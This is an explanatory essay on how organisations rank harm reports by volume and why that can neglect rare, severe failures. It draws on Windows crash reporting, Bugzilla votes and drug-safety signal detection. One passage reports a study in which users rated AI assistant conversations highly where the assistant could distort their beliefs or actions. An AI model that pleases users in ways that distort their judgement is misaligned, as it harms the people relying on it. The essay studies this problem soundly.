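# Popularity-weighted harm reporting and the neglect of rare, severe AI failures

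## How harm reports are collected and ranked

In popularity-weighted triage, an organisation ranks reported failures by how many people reported, voted on or complained about them, and examines those at the top first. Software companies, drug regulators, social media platforms and AI developers all have to choose which reports to examine first when staff cannot examine them all. A count is the simplest guide and often a good one, since a fault that draws many complaints has usually affected many people. But it can give too little weight to failures that are rare but severe, or that affect a small group. Few people encounter such failures, so few report them, and they can stay near the bottom of the list while someone is seriously harmed.

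### What counts as a report, and who sends it

A harm report tells an organisation that a product or service has hurt someone, or could. Organisations differ in which of these reports they accept. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared form for reporting problems with AI systems, uses "flaw" as its broadest term, for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a "hazard" is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A channel that accepts only incidents will have no record of a hazard, however severe, until it leads to one.

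Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm when a single model affects many people. The same failures might therefore be recorded as one incident in one database and fifty in another.

Reports come from users, employees, outside researchers, journalists and automatic monitors, which scan a system's logs or outputs for signs of trouble. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems, and eight described bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, Yan and colleagues found that people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms also leave no trace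 on a server. When a person acts on bad medical advice at home, for example, the developer learns of it only if somebody reports it.

How well reports can be interpreted also depends on who receives them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes channels run by the developer, by an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital with an AI note-taker) and by an outside body (such as a government agency or charity). The developer knows how many people use the product and when it changed. An outside body knows little beyond the reports, so it can't easily tell whether two hundred complaints came from a thousand users or ten million.

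### Why organisations count

Examining a report takes skilled labour. In computer security, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes analysts who must check that an attacker could exploit the flaw, assess its impact, and remove duplicates and false claims. Analysts used to rely on the quality of the writing, because a clear report usually resulted from careful work. Writing quality is now a less reliable sign, because anyone can use a language model to produce a well-structured report of a flaw that does not exist.

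Forms for reporting AI problems often lack standard fields for details that developers need to fix a fault. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that their forms ran from 7 fields to 53. Most recorded the model's name but had no standard place for its version or how the user accessed it. A longer form would speed up triage, but it would also put people off reporting.

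Report volume is the number of reports, votes, flags or complaints about one failure. Software can count these before anyone reads them. The usual signals are votes on a public bug list, duplicate reports, flags on a post, thumbs up or down on a chatbot's answer, complaint totals and the amount of news coverage.

These signals measure different things. Complaints come mostly from people who experienced the problem, while votes also come from people who only agree that it matters. News coverage depends on how good a story the failure makes, and Dai and colleagues observe that many serious flaws are not "clickworthy". Ratings measure satisfaction, which can be higher when a conversation is potentially harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found above-baseline rates of thumbs-up ratings for conversations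 with a moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Few organisations rank reports by volume alone. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a systematic review, treats severity as a critical criterion for ranking both software bugs and cloud incidents, and describes a large body of research on predicting severity from a report's text. Popularity distorts rankings most when nobody has assigned a severity rating, the rating is wrong, or a large enough number of reports can outweigh it.

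### Two formulas

Four quantities are enough to show what a count leaves out. Exposure is how much a system is used, measured in people, conversations or miles. The chance of harm is the share of that use that ends in harm. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report the harm. Severity is how bad the harm is for one affected person or in one event. Then:

Expected reports = exposure × chance of harm × reporting rate

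Expected harm = exposure × chance of harm × severity

Both formulas contain the number of people harmed, which is exposure multiplied by the chance of harm. Counting reports works as well as it does because, other things being equal, more victims mean more reports. But the formula for expected reports has no severity term, so a fatal failure and a merely annoying one produce the same expected number of reports if they harm equally many people who are equally willing to report. Smaller exposed groups also produce fewer reports, and reluctance to report lowers the number further.

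Dividing the second formula by the first gives the harm per report, which equals severity divided by the reporting rate. Ranking failures by report volume puts them in the right order when this ratio is roughly the same for all of them, but the order can be badly wrong when the ratio varies widely.

Suppose a hypothetical AI assistant has three faults. Fault A garbles tables, Fault B gives dangerous advice about medicine doses, and Fault C makes speech recognition fail on a dialect that only 200,000 of the users speak. Severity is measured in arbitrary points, and one garbled table counts as 1 point.

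| Fault | People exposed | Chance of harm | Reporting rate | Severity | Expected reports | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: garbled tables | 10 million | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| B: dangerous dose advice | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| C: dialect not recognised | 200,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 10 | 200 | 400,000 |

Ranking the problems by number of reports gives the order A, C, B, and ranking them by expected harm reverses it. Each report of a garbled table (A) represents 50 points of harm, each report about the dialect (C) 2,000, and each report of dangerous dose advice (B) 200,000. If B's five reports are spread over a year, the chance that none arrives in a given month is about two in three.

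The reporting rates in the table are made up, but low rates are realistic. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal AI coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and did so at least once in about 2% of conversations. Clicking a thumb is also far less work than writing a complaint.

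The severity points are the weak part of the example because somebody has to choose them. B harms 100 people and A harms 100,000, so B ranks above A only if one case of dangerous dose advice is more than 1,000 times as bad as one garbled table. To rank above C, B needs a severity of more than 4,000. If pharmacists or relatives caught most of the bad doses, a fair average for B might be 500 points, which would give it an expected harm of 50,000 and rightly put it at the bottom of the list. C's rank above A depends much less on the exact points chosen, since any severity above 2.5 is enough.

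Higher reporting rates would not fix the ranking. If speakers of the dialect reported as readily as the people with garbled tables, C would draw 800 reports instead of 200, still fewer than A. If every victim of the dose advice reported it, B would draw 100 and still come last.

### Who reports, and how often

The reporting rate is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because a harm that nobody reports looks the same as a harm that never happened. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied this problem in reports of street flooding to 311, New York's line for requesting city services. They define the reporting rate as the probability of a report given that the event occurred, and they estimate it by comparing neighbouring districts. If every district around one with no reports has reported a flood, that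 district probably flooded too. Reporting rates were higher in areas with more white residents and more owner-occupied homes. A city that sends inspectors only where people complain will therefore neglect areas where residents are less likely to report a flood.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates reporting rates from the reports alone, using duplicates. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is down, and the pace of further reports before the city inspects it shows how readily people in that area report. If they call about once every four days, the tree probably lay there for about four days, on average, before the first call. Applied to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department, the method showed that residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable incidents at three times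 the rate of residents of Queens. It requires that several people can see the same event, so it would not work for private conversations with a chatbot.

Housing complaints follow a similar pattern. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that neighbourhoods that under-reported had larger minority populations, higher unemployment and more people with limited English.

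Liu and colleagues also found that people reported hazardous incidents at substantially higher rates than minor ones. This supports ranking by volume, since the number of reports can then partly reflect severity. Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction usually caused by a drug, over six years. Only 4% of those episodes reached the national monitoring programme.

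### What silence is worth

A failure that no one has reported may still occur. Under the rule of three, an event that has not happened to any of *n* people could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or no complications.

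If the rate of harm is *p*, the chance that none of *n* people is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing no harm is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the makers of the assistant in the example had watched 10,000 people use it before release and seen no dangerous dose advice, the true rate could still have been 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 3,000 of 10 million users would be affected, thirty times the number that fault B harms. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the makers would have to observe 300,000 people without seeing a single case.

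All of this assumes that every case would be recorded, but voluntary reporting misses most cases. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where finding no cases means more if 99% of a population has answered than if 10% has. For harm reports, a reasonable adjustment is to multiply *n* by the reporting rate before applying the rule. At a reporting rate of 5%, receiving no reports from 10 million users is equivalent to fully observing 500,000 users and finding no cases, so about 60 of the 10 million could still have been harmed. For the 200,000 dialect speakers, at a rate of 0.5%, it is equivalent to observing only 1,000, so up to 0.3% of the group, or 600 people, could have been harmed without a single report. These estimates are for the favourable case in which the team knows the reporting rate.

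### The argument against ranking by volume

The case against popularity-weighted triage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations with more reports than they can examine tend to take them in order of volume.
2. Volume does not track severity.
3. Harms that are rare, or that fall on a small group, produce little volume.
4. So when such harms are severe, they wait too long.

The third premise follows from the formula for expected reports, unless the few people affected report far more often than everyone else. The other premises are claims about how organisations and people behave, and they may hold in one field but not another. They can be tested against the experience of software makers, drug regulators, security teams, social media platforms and AI companies, which have all counted reports.

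The claim that report volume does not track severity is the one most open to dispute, given what Liu and colleagues found about hazards. If the reporting rate rose in exact proportion to severity, each report would represent the same amount of harm, and a simple count would be enough. But a reporting rate cannot exceed 100%. If 2% of affected people report a trivial fault, universal reporting of a grave one raises the volume per victim only fiftyfold, and a fatal overdose is much more than fifty times as bad as a garbled table. Volume might therefore separate nuisances from moderate harms quite well and still fail for the most severe harms.

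The premises also don't establish that the delay is too long. A delay is too long only if an earlier review would have prevented harm and justified taking staff time from other work. Dai and colleagues note that one person's bad experience does not necessarily imply a fault in the system, whereas many similar reports may point to one. Five reports of dangerous dose advice could reflect five poisonings, or two poisonings, a misreading and two hoaxes. Two thousand reports of garbled tables leave much less doubt that the fault is real, so a team that investigates the five dosing reports first accepts that it will spend some of its time on false alarms.

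## Windows crash reports and votes on software bugs

When a program crashes or hangs on a Windows computer, Windows Error Reporting can send Microsoft a report. By 2009 the service ran on about a billion computers, and teams across the company used the number of reports to decide which bugs to fix first. Few organisations have ranked failures by volume so openly or on such a scale.

### How Windows counts crashes

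*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the Windows crash-reporting service and was written by the people who built it. When a program crashes, software on the user's machine labels the crash, mostly using the program's name and version, the component that failed and where in its code it stopped. If the user agrees to send a report, Microsoft's servers receive the label and add one to the count for a "bucket", a collection of reports that probably share a cause. Over 90% of reports end there, because Microsoft already has enough data about the fault. For the rest, the servers request an extract of the computer's memory. About 500 rules then analyse the extract and may move the report to a different bucket. Programmers sort the buckets by size and start with the largest.

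Raymond Chen, a Microsoft programmer, publicly described the ranking in *How many failure reports does a bug have to get...* (2010). He wrote that each report "is basically a vote for that failure" and quoted a colleague, Paul Betts, as saying, "It's like a popularity contest, but of failure." No fixed number of reports guarantees a fix. A few hundred reports will move a failure into the upper part of the ranking for some components, while others require hundreds of thousands.

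Microsoft had a good reason to work this way. By Chen's estimate, 1% of the bugs cause half of the crashes. Glerum and colleagues give figures for a test version of Office 2010 that 9,000 people inside the company had installed, with the buckets ranked by size and the reports divided into quarters. The first quarter of the reports fell into a tiny share of the buckets, from 0.057% in Word to 0.227% in Excel. The last quarter was spread over 88% to 93% of them. In Word, the average bucket in the first group held about 1,600 times as many reports as the average bucket in the last, so fixing one bug at the top of the list could prevent as many crashes as fixing 1,600 at the bottom.

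Glerum and colleagues defend ranking bugs by report count because the counts direct programmers to the most widespread bugs, not only to those that trouble "the loudest customers", and because rarer bugs move up the list once programmers have fixed the common ones. The 500 largest buckets held 65% of all reports for Windows Vista and 58% for its first service pack, a later release that included many fixes. The service also helped programmers isolate bugs that had been in Windows and Office for more than five years and occurred too rarely to reproduce in a laboratory.

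The first defence is strong. Vista computers submitted an estimated 70% to 80% of their error reports, a far higher rate than in any channel that relies on people to write complaints, and the rate probably varied less from one fault to another. A crash count is therefore a fairly good measure of how often a fault occurs. The second defence depends on programmers fixing common bugs faster than new ones appear. In 2005 Microsoft was seeing an average of 25 new and 100 revised drivers (the programs that operate hardware) every day. A fault that crashes a few computers and destroys their data could wait a long time if new, more common bugs keep going ahead of it.

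Glerum and colleagues also found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug that came through the service than one that a person had reported. They attribute the difference to the service recording the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. This is evidence that automatic reports are easier to act on, but it doesn't show whether the largest buckets were the right ones to open first.

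Some of Microsoft's own guidance went further and treated the count as a measure of severity. In a note on crash reports from Windows Embedded CE, its system for small devices, Microsoft (2010) said that support staff could judge an issue's severity, as well as its priority, by the number of crashes in its bucket. This method does little harm where most crashes affect the user about equally, perhaps through a restart and some lost work, but it fails when a crash is a sign of something much worse.

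### When the count itself is wrong

The service counts reports, and a few computers can send many of them. In 2007 a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart repeatedly, and one infected computer sent 27,000 reports. Chen reported in *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data for Explorer* (2008) that variants of a single virus accounted for the top six causes of crash reports from Explorer, the program that displays Windows folders, with 4 to 6 million units each. The most common real bug ranked seventh, with 50,000. Volume still helped against Renos because the surge in reports was hard to miss. Within three days of Microsoft releasing an update that could detect the program, reports fell from a peak of almost 1.2 million a day to under 100,000.

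Counting also depends on the service recognising when crashes have the same cause. In *Microspeak* (2020), Chen describes a failure known inside Microsoft as "bucket spray". If the label includes something that changes each time, such as a timestamp, the service puts every crash in a new bucket. A fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can then produce tens of thousands of buckets with one crash report each, none large enough for the system to open a bug report automatically. Spray therefore undermines even a policy of fixing the most common faults first. Chen added in a comment that the nature of the failure also helps determine whether the system opens a bug report.

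Between 4.4% and 10% of the Office reports were alone in their buckets. Glerum and colleagues assumed that the service had misfiled all of them, because in their experience "real bugs are always encountered more than once". That assumption is sensible for estimating how well the grouping works, but it would be risky in triage, because a programmer who expects lone reports to be misfiled has little reason to open one, and a lone report may be the first sign of a serious bug.

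### One crash report among millions

Microsoft found one of the most serious flaws in the history of Windows through such a report. John Lambert, who worked on security at the company, told the story on Jack Rhysider's podcast *Darknet Diaries*. In 2007 a customer had alerted Microsoft to an attack through an unknown flaw in its DNS software, which looks up internet addresses. Lambert and his colleagues went back to the crash reports and found that traces of the attack had reached Microsoft much earlier. The software was so reliable that its only reported crashes came from failed attacks, but nobody had picked them out from the mass of other reports.

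Lambert began searching for more. Failed attacks often crash the program they target, for instance because the attacker wrote the code for an English version of Windows and ran it on a Chinese one. He studied these failure patterns and concentrated on the programs that attackers were likely to use, which cut about a billion reports a month to hundreds of thousands.

On 25 September 2008, Lambert opened a report from Service Host, a Windows process that had already produced many millions of crash reports. Most came from attacks on an older flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2006. This report also contained attack code, but it used a technique Lambert had never seen in attacks on the old flaw, and the computer already had the patch. He could not find the new flaw, so he asked a colleague named Andrew for help. Andrew was reluctant to take an engineer off a confirmed vulnerability "to potentially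 chase a ghost", so he examined the report himself. After a couple of days he found the flaw. It affected every version of Windows and allowed an attacker to take control of a computer remotely without a password. A worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) could exploit it. Lambert recalls having one crash report when they alerted the company's crisis manager.

The numbers Microsoft could see stayed small. In LevelBlue's *10 Years On*, a set of interviews with the people who handled the response, Phillip Misner remembers one or two detections a day, then twelve on 15 October. *MS08-067*, a retrospective slide deck by Mador, Childs and Misner, dates the first attacks to 17 August and shows no count above twelve in the data Microsoft had before it released the fix. If Microsoft had ranked crashes by volume, these would have been near the bottom of a list that grew by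 tens of millions of entries a day.

Microsoft had planned to include the fix in its November updates, but the rise in crashes from one or two to twelve did help persuade it to release the fix early, on 23 October, as bulletin MS08-067. The rise was informative because Lambert had already worked out which crashes to count.

The computers crashed only when the attack failed, so a better attack would have produced even fewer reports. Lambert could not tell whether each crash represented a hundred attempts or a thousand. After the release, Microsoft retrieved logs from the attacker's own servers, and with the later data included, the slides by Mador and colleagues show counts as high as 159. For this kind of harm, the number of reports can fall as the danger grows, because an attacker who perfects the code causes no crashes.

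The early fix limited the damage but did not prevent it. Windows computers installed about 409 million copies of the update in the first week. Attackers studied the update to learn how the flaw worked, and about a month later a worm called Conficker began to exploit the flaw. According to Rhysider, the worm infected ten million computers. Lambert believes that if his team had missed the crash, the original attacker could have kept using the flaw for a very long time.

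This case is famous because the lead was good, so it doesn't show that engineers should chase every odd crash. Lambert says that an engineer can spend hours on a report that seems real and turns out not to be, and Andrew's confirmed vulnerability also needed attention. Lambert's search succeeded because he had first worked out what a failed attack looks like, which gave him a reason to open that report and leave millions of others alone.

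### Deleted files and the Feedback Hub

Windows Error Reporting detects failures such as crashes, hangs and failed installations. It may not detect a program that deletes a user's photographs while otherwise running normally. Microsoft depends on people to report faults like these, and one of its main channels is the Feedback Hub, an app in which users report problems and upvote each other's reports.

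In October 2018 Microsoft paused a Windows 10 update two days after release because it was deleting some users' files. According to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), users had reported data loss in 0.01% of installations. At that rate, about 10,000 people would have lost files if the update had reached 100 million computers. The bug came from an attempt to fix a nuisance. Some users who had moved their documents to a new location had complained that an earlier update left them with empty duplicate folders. Microsoft added code to remove the duplicates, but in combination with another change, it deleted old folders that still had files in them.

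Volunteer testers had described the file-deletion bug in the Feedback Hub before the release. Fortune (2018) reported that nobody had flagged it because it seemed to affect only a few users, which would be a clear failure of popularity-weighted triage. *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft*, however, cites sources who told Windows Central that engineers had seen the reports and mistaken them for an older, harmless fault. For two years, a few users a month had complained of deleted files when Windows had only signed them in to a temporary account and their files were safe in the usual one. If the sources are right, the engineers misclassified a severe fault, and low volume was at most part of the problem.

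Microsoft responded by letting users rate the severity of the problems they report, which it expected to help "even when feedback volume is low". Windows Central predicted that many users would exaggerate. If its sources were right about the cause, the ratings would not have distinguished real file loss from the harmless fault, because people in a temporary account believed their files were gone too and would have rated the problem just as severe. An engineer had to examine one of the new reports closely to tell the two apart.

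### Votes that developers ignore

Bugzilla, a bug tracker whose users include Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) and KDE (a community that writes free desktop software), has let people vote directly on bugs. According to Bugzilla's *Voting* page, each user gets a limited number of votes for the bugs they want fixed, and an administrator can set a threshold at which a bug moves automatically from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". Limiting votes favours the most popular complaints. On Mozilla's tracker, one user with ten votes for the browser complained that the bugs left over might never get any votes, because everybody else would use theirs in the same way.

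Preliminary evidence suggests that voting gave ordinary Firefox users some influence. People who took no other part in the project tended to vote for bugs in the part of Firefox closest to the user, and core developers contributed more to patches for bugs with more votes. Votes may have drawn developers' attention, although important bugs could also have attracted both votes and attention.

However, many developers say they mostly ignore votes. In *Remove or rename vote support* (2007), a user called higuita asked Mozilla to drop the voting feature because it gave people the false impression that they could help choose what got fixed. Supporters replied that votes kept "I want this too" comments out of the technical discussion. One developer consulted the list of most-voted bugs but didn't trust it, because a link from a popular website could send a crowd to a single bug. Mozilla kept the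 feature.

Mozilla stopped using votes to confirm bugs after *disabling vote-to-confirm on bugzilla.mozilla.org* (Jones, 2011) proposed the change. Gervase Markham explained the original reasoning that a bug with five votes probably exists. Others answered that people voted for features they wanted, or voted only to receive email about a bug, and that thirty people adding "me too" might have thirty different problems. Markham then searched the previous year's bugs and found that votes had confirmed only one.

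Graham (2023), in *Do you use votes on Bugzilla tickets to help you make decisions?*, told fellow KDE developers that votes were "generally meaningless" and asked whether anyone used them. Sitter had never looked at them, and Rempt replied, "I'm an adult, I can set my own priorities." Ernst found them useful as one more sign of how many people a bug affected. He considered the number of duplicate reports a very imprecise measure of this, because a bug that is hard to search for collects more of them. KDE switched voting off a month later, and Graham said that it was looking into using the number of people who follow a bug to help set its priority.

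These replies weaken the first premise of the argument against ranking by volume, that organisations tend to handle the most-reported problems first. Votes cannot push a rare bug down the list if nobody sorts by them. But developers who set their own priorities don't necessarily put the most severe bugs first. *Channeling Firefox Developers*, an earlier analysis of Firefox bug reports, found that, other things being equal, developers increasingly ignored reports from outsiders. A small group of users that includes no developers could therefore have its bugs neglected whether votes or developers set the priorities.

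### Severity ratings and the pull of volume

Mozilla now requires a severity rating for every Firefox defect. Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla* states that the purpose is to make sure its teams do not miss critical issues. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* guide lists crashes with data loss as an example of the highest level, S1. A bug can reach the second level, S2, by being either bad enough or frequent enough.

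Because the rating combines how bad a bug is with how often it occurs, volume can raise or lower it. Mozilla's automatic assistant prompts developers to reconsider low ratings on popular bugs. In one message, reproduced on Launchpad (the bug tracker for Ubuntu Linux), it requested a higher rating for an S3 bug with 34 duplicates, 113 votes and 99 followers. The rules on Mozilla's *BugBot* page also provide for lowering the rating of a severe or frequent crash when its volume becomes very low. This makes sense if the crash was rated highly because it was common. But when a crash that destroys data becomes less common, fewer people lose their files, but each person's loss is just as bad.

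The ratings also depend on who assigns them. One of the 20 Mozilla developers whose interviews were analysed in *A Qualitative Study of Mozilla's Process Management Practices* (Baysal and Holmes, 2012) complained that severity "can be misused because anyone can set it". Even careful ratings can be lost when a team merges duplicates. *Suggest increasing the severity when duplicate bugs have higher severity* (Mujahid, 2022) gives the example of a Firefox bug that a team had rated S4 because its effect on accessibility was not apparent. A second report made the effect clear and had the more serious rating of S2, but the team closed it as a duplicate and the open bug kept its S4 rating. Mozilla has since added a check that alerts developers when a duplicate has a more serious rating than the open bug.

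## Drug safety reports and rare side effects

Drug regulators seldom disagree about severity the way software developers can, because liver failure is clearly worse than nausea. They find it harder to establish whether a drug caused an illness, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Over several decades, regulators have developed ranking methods that can put a side effect with four reports ahead of one with eighty.

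### Why regulators depend on reports

Companies often test a new medicine on only a few thousand people before approval. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients could miss a reaction that affects as many as 1 in 1,000. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, the very old and people with several illnesses, who may react differently.

Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after approval. Companies must pass on the reports they receive, but reporting is voluntary for patients and, in many countries, for doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its reports in a database called FAERS, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines for the EU, runs EudraVigilance. The World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling national reports in 1968, hoping to prevent another disaster like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth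 defects. The WHO's database, VigiBase, held more than 21 million reports from over 130 countries by the end of 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts almost 1.8 million reports on authorised medicines in one year, or about 4,800 a day, which is too many for anyone to study them all closely. Each report describes one patient, the event and the suspected medicines, so EudraVigilance alone can't show how often a side effect occurs.

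### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators get around the missing rate by comparing reports with other reports. Disproportionality is how much more often an event appears in reports about one product than in reports about all others. A common measure of it is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = share of the drug's reports that mention the event ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

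Suppose that Drug X has 200 reports and all other drugs together have 100,000.

| Event | Reports for Drug X | Reports for all other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 80 (40%) | 30,000 (30%) | 1.33 |
| Liver failure | 4 (2%) | 100 (0.1%) | 20 |

Drug X has 20 times as many reports of nausea as of liver failure, but nausea is common in reports about every drug. If Drug X were like other drugs, its 200 reports would include about 60 of nausea and 0.2 of liver failure.

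The ratio works without exposure figures because exposure cancels out. If twice as many people took Drug X, its reports of nausea and of liver failure should both double, so their shares of the drug's reports would stay the same. The shares also wouldn't change if users of Drug X were twice as likely as other patients to report every kind of side effect.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the measure on British reports. They counted a drug and an event as a possible signal, meaning a link worth investigating, if the PRR was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4 and there were at least 3 reports. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty. In the example, liver failure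 has a chi-squared of about 70 and meets all three criteria. Nausea has a chi-squared of about 9.5, so the excess is probably not due to chance, but its PRR is below 2.

The minimum of three reports excludes single cases, however striking, because one or two reports can easily come from a misdiagnosis, a duplicate or a coincidence. With only two reports of liver failure, Drug X would fail the rule despite a PRR of 10 and a chi-squared of about 16. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* notes that some analysts require five reports.

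The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that low thresholds produce more false leads than reviewers can handle, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real side effects. Its preferred method is to flag a pair when the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, the range of values that the data plausibly support, is above 1. When there are too many false leads, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports rather than the required ratio. This is sensible for drugs that slightly raise the risk of a common illness, but it delays the detection of rare harms.

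Under the European rule, Drug X's nausea would also count as disproportionate, because the interval around its 1.33 starts at about 1.12. A statistical test can link a drug to an event but can't show whether the event is worth reviewing, so the agency filters the results using a list of important medical events.

### Events that need only one report

The European Medicines Agency keeps a much shorter list of "designated medical events", which its *Signal management* page describes as inherently serious and often caused by medicines. The list has about 60 terms, including acute liver failure and toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin reaction that went largely unreported in Canada. Reviewers look at even a single report of these events, whatever the statistics show. Some AI laws now contain similar rules for serious incidents.

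Events are on the list partly because they are severe and partly because medicines often cause them. If medicines cause most cases of a condition, a single report is fairly strong evidence that one of the patient's medicines was responsible, though it doesn't show which one. The programmers who ranked Windows crashes assumed that a lone report was a filing error, but European reviewers have medical grounds to assume the opposite about these events.

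By the same reasoning, the list leaves out common conditions such as heart attacks, because a single case is weak evidence against any drug. A medicine that raises the risk of heart attack by half could kill many more people than one that occasionally destroys the liver, but regulators can detect the heart attack risk only by comparing the number of cases with the number expected. The guideline also warns that the seriousness of an event has no obvious bearing on whether the medicine caused it. Giving priority to every report of a death would therefore produce many false leads.

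It isn't clear that designation speeds up detection. Among 4,520 signals that regulators and researchers communicated between 1986 and 2020, those about designated events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for the rest. Both groups typically took about a decade from the first report to a public communication, though signals based on well-documented reports took only two or three years. Many of these signals predate the European list or came from organisations that did not use it, so this is weak evidence against designation speeding up detection. But a median of 15 suggests that people rarely acted on one or two reports, even for events that usually point to a drug as the cause.

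### Adding seriousness and report quality

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages VigiBase for the WHO, was among the first to combine several criteria for choosing which reports to review. In *Introducing triage logic as a new strategy for the detection of signals*, Ståhl, Lindquist and colleagues (2004) described a screening method that gave reviewers too many drug–event pairs to examine one by one. They tried several filters on the data for the first quarter of 2001 and kept three, which selected for rapid increases in reports, serious reactions to new drugs, and topics of special interest. Together these left about 600 pairs a quarter, a manageable number to review, but Ståhl and colleagues acknowledged that the filters might exclude some real signals.

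The centre later developed vigiRank, a score that takes account of the quality of the reports. A pair scores higher for disproportionality, well-documented reports, recent reports, reports with a written account of the case, and the number of countries where the pair stands out. Scores can range from 0.011 to 0.34, according to *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017). A pair with disproportionality alone scores only 0.023. The paper's fictional example of a pair with just eight reports scores 0.19, because some of the reports are recent and detailed and they come from several countries.

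Caster and colleagues then tested the score in practice. In May 2014 the centre's staff looked at pairs of a drug that had been in VigiBase for at most five years and a reaction that the WHO's terminology classes as critical. They considered only pairs with no more than 30 reports, from at least two countries, and worked down from the highest score. Of the 194 pairs they assessed, 6 (3.1%) became signals that the centre sent to national regulators. Between 2009 and 2013, when the centre used disproportionality alone, 19 of 1,592 similar pairs (1.2%) did.

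Six signals is a small number, and the two periods differed in staff and working methods. In 2014 the reviewers took only the highest-scoring pairs, while earlier they had assessed every pair that crossed a threshold for the first time. The comparison measures how much effort each discovery took, but not how many real side effects had low scores and went unread. Seriousness helped determine which pairs were considered but was not part of the score, and a reaction reported from only one country could not qualify.

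Other systems build severity into the score. *The safety profiles of avacopan on microscopic polyangiitis and granulomatosis with polyangiitis*, a study of one drug's side effects, rates each signal on its number of reports, statistical strength, share of deaths, place on the European lists and supporting evidence. Because the number of reports still counts, a rare reaction needs higher scores on the other four criteria to reach the same total as a common one.

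### Clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early March 2021, several people in Austria developed blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine from the same batch. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) was reassuring at first. By 9 March there had been 22 reports of clots among 3 million vaccinated people in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), no more than would be expected without vaccination. A day later the agency had 30 reports and reached the same conclusion, although Denmark had paused vaccinations after a death. According to Health Policy Watch, 17 countries suspended the vaccine at least temporarily.

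On 18 March the European Medicines Agency announced the results of a more detailed review. About 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by 16 March, and there had been 469 reports of clots, still fewer than expected. But a few cases were unusual because the patients also had low levels of platelets, which help blood to clot. There were 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 7 of disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form in many blood vessels at once. Nine of these 25 patients had died.

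The agency then compared the number of cases in people under 50 in the two weeks after vaccination with the number predicted from pre-pandemic figures. It expected 1.35 cases of brain-vein clots, and there were 12. It expected fewer than one case of disseminated intravascular coagulation, and there were five. Older people showed no similar excess.

If 1.35 cases was the correct expectation, the probability of seeing 12 or more by chance was less than one in a million. That expectation was doubtful, because these conditions are rare and because COVID-19 also causes clots. But even if the true figure was three times as high, the probability would be only about 1 in 1,000. The agency concluded that a link was possible but not proven, and that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. In April it added the condition to the vaccine's listed side effects.

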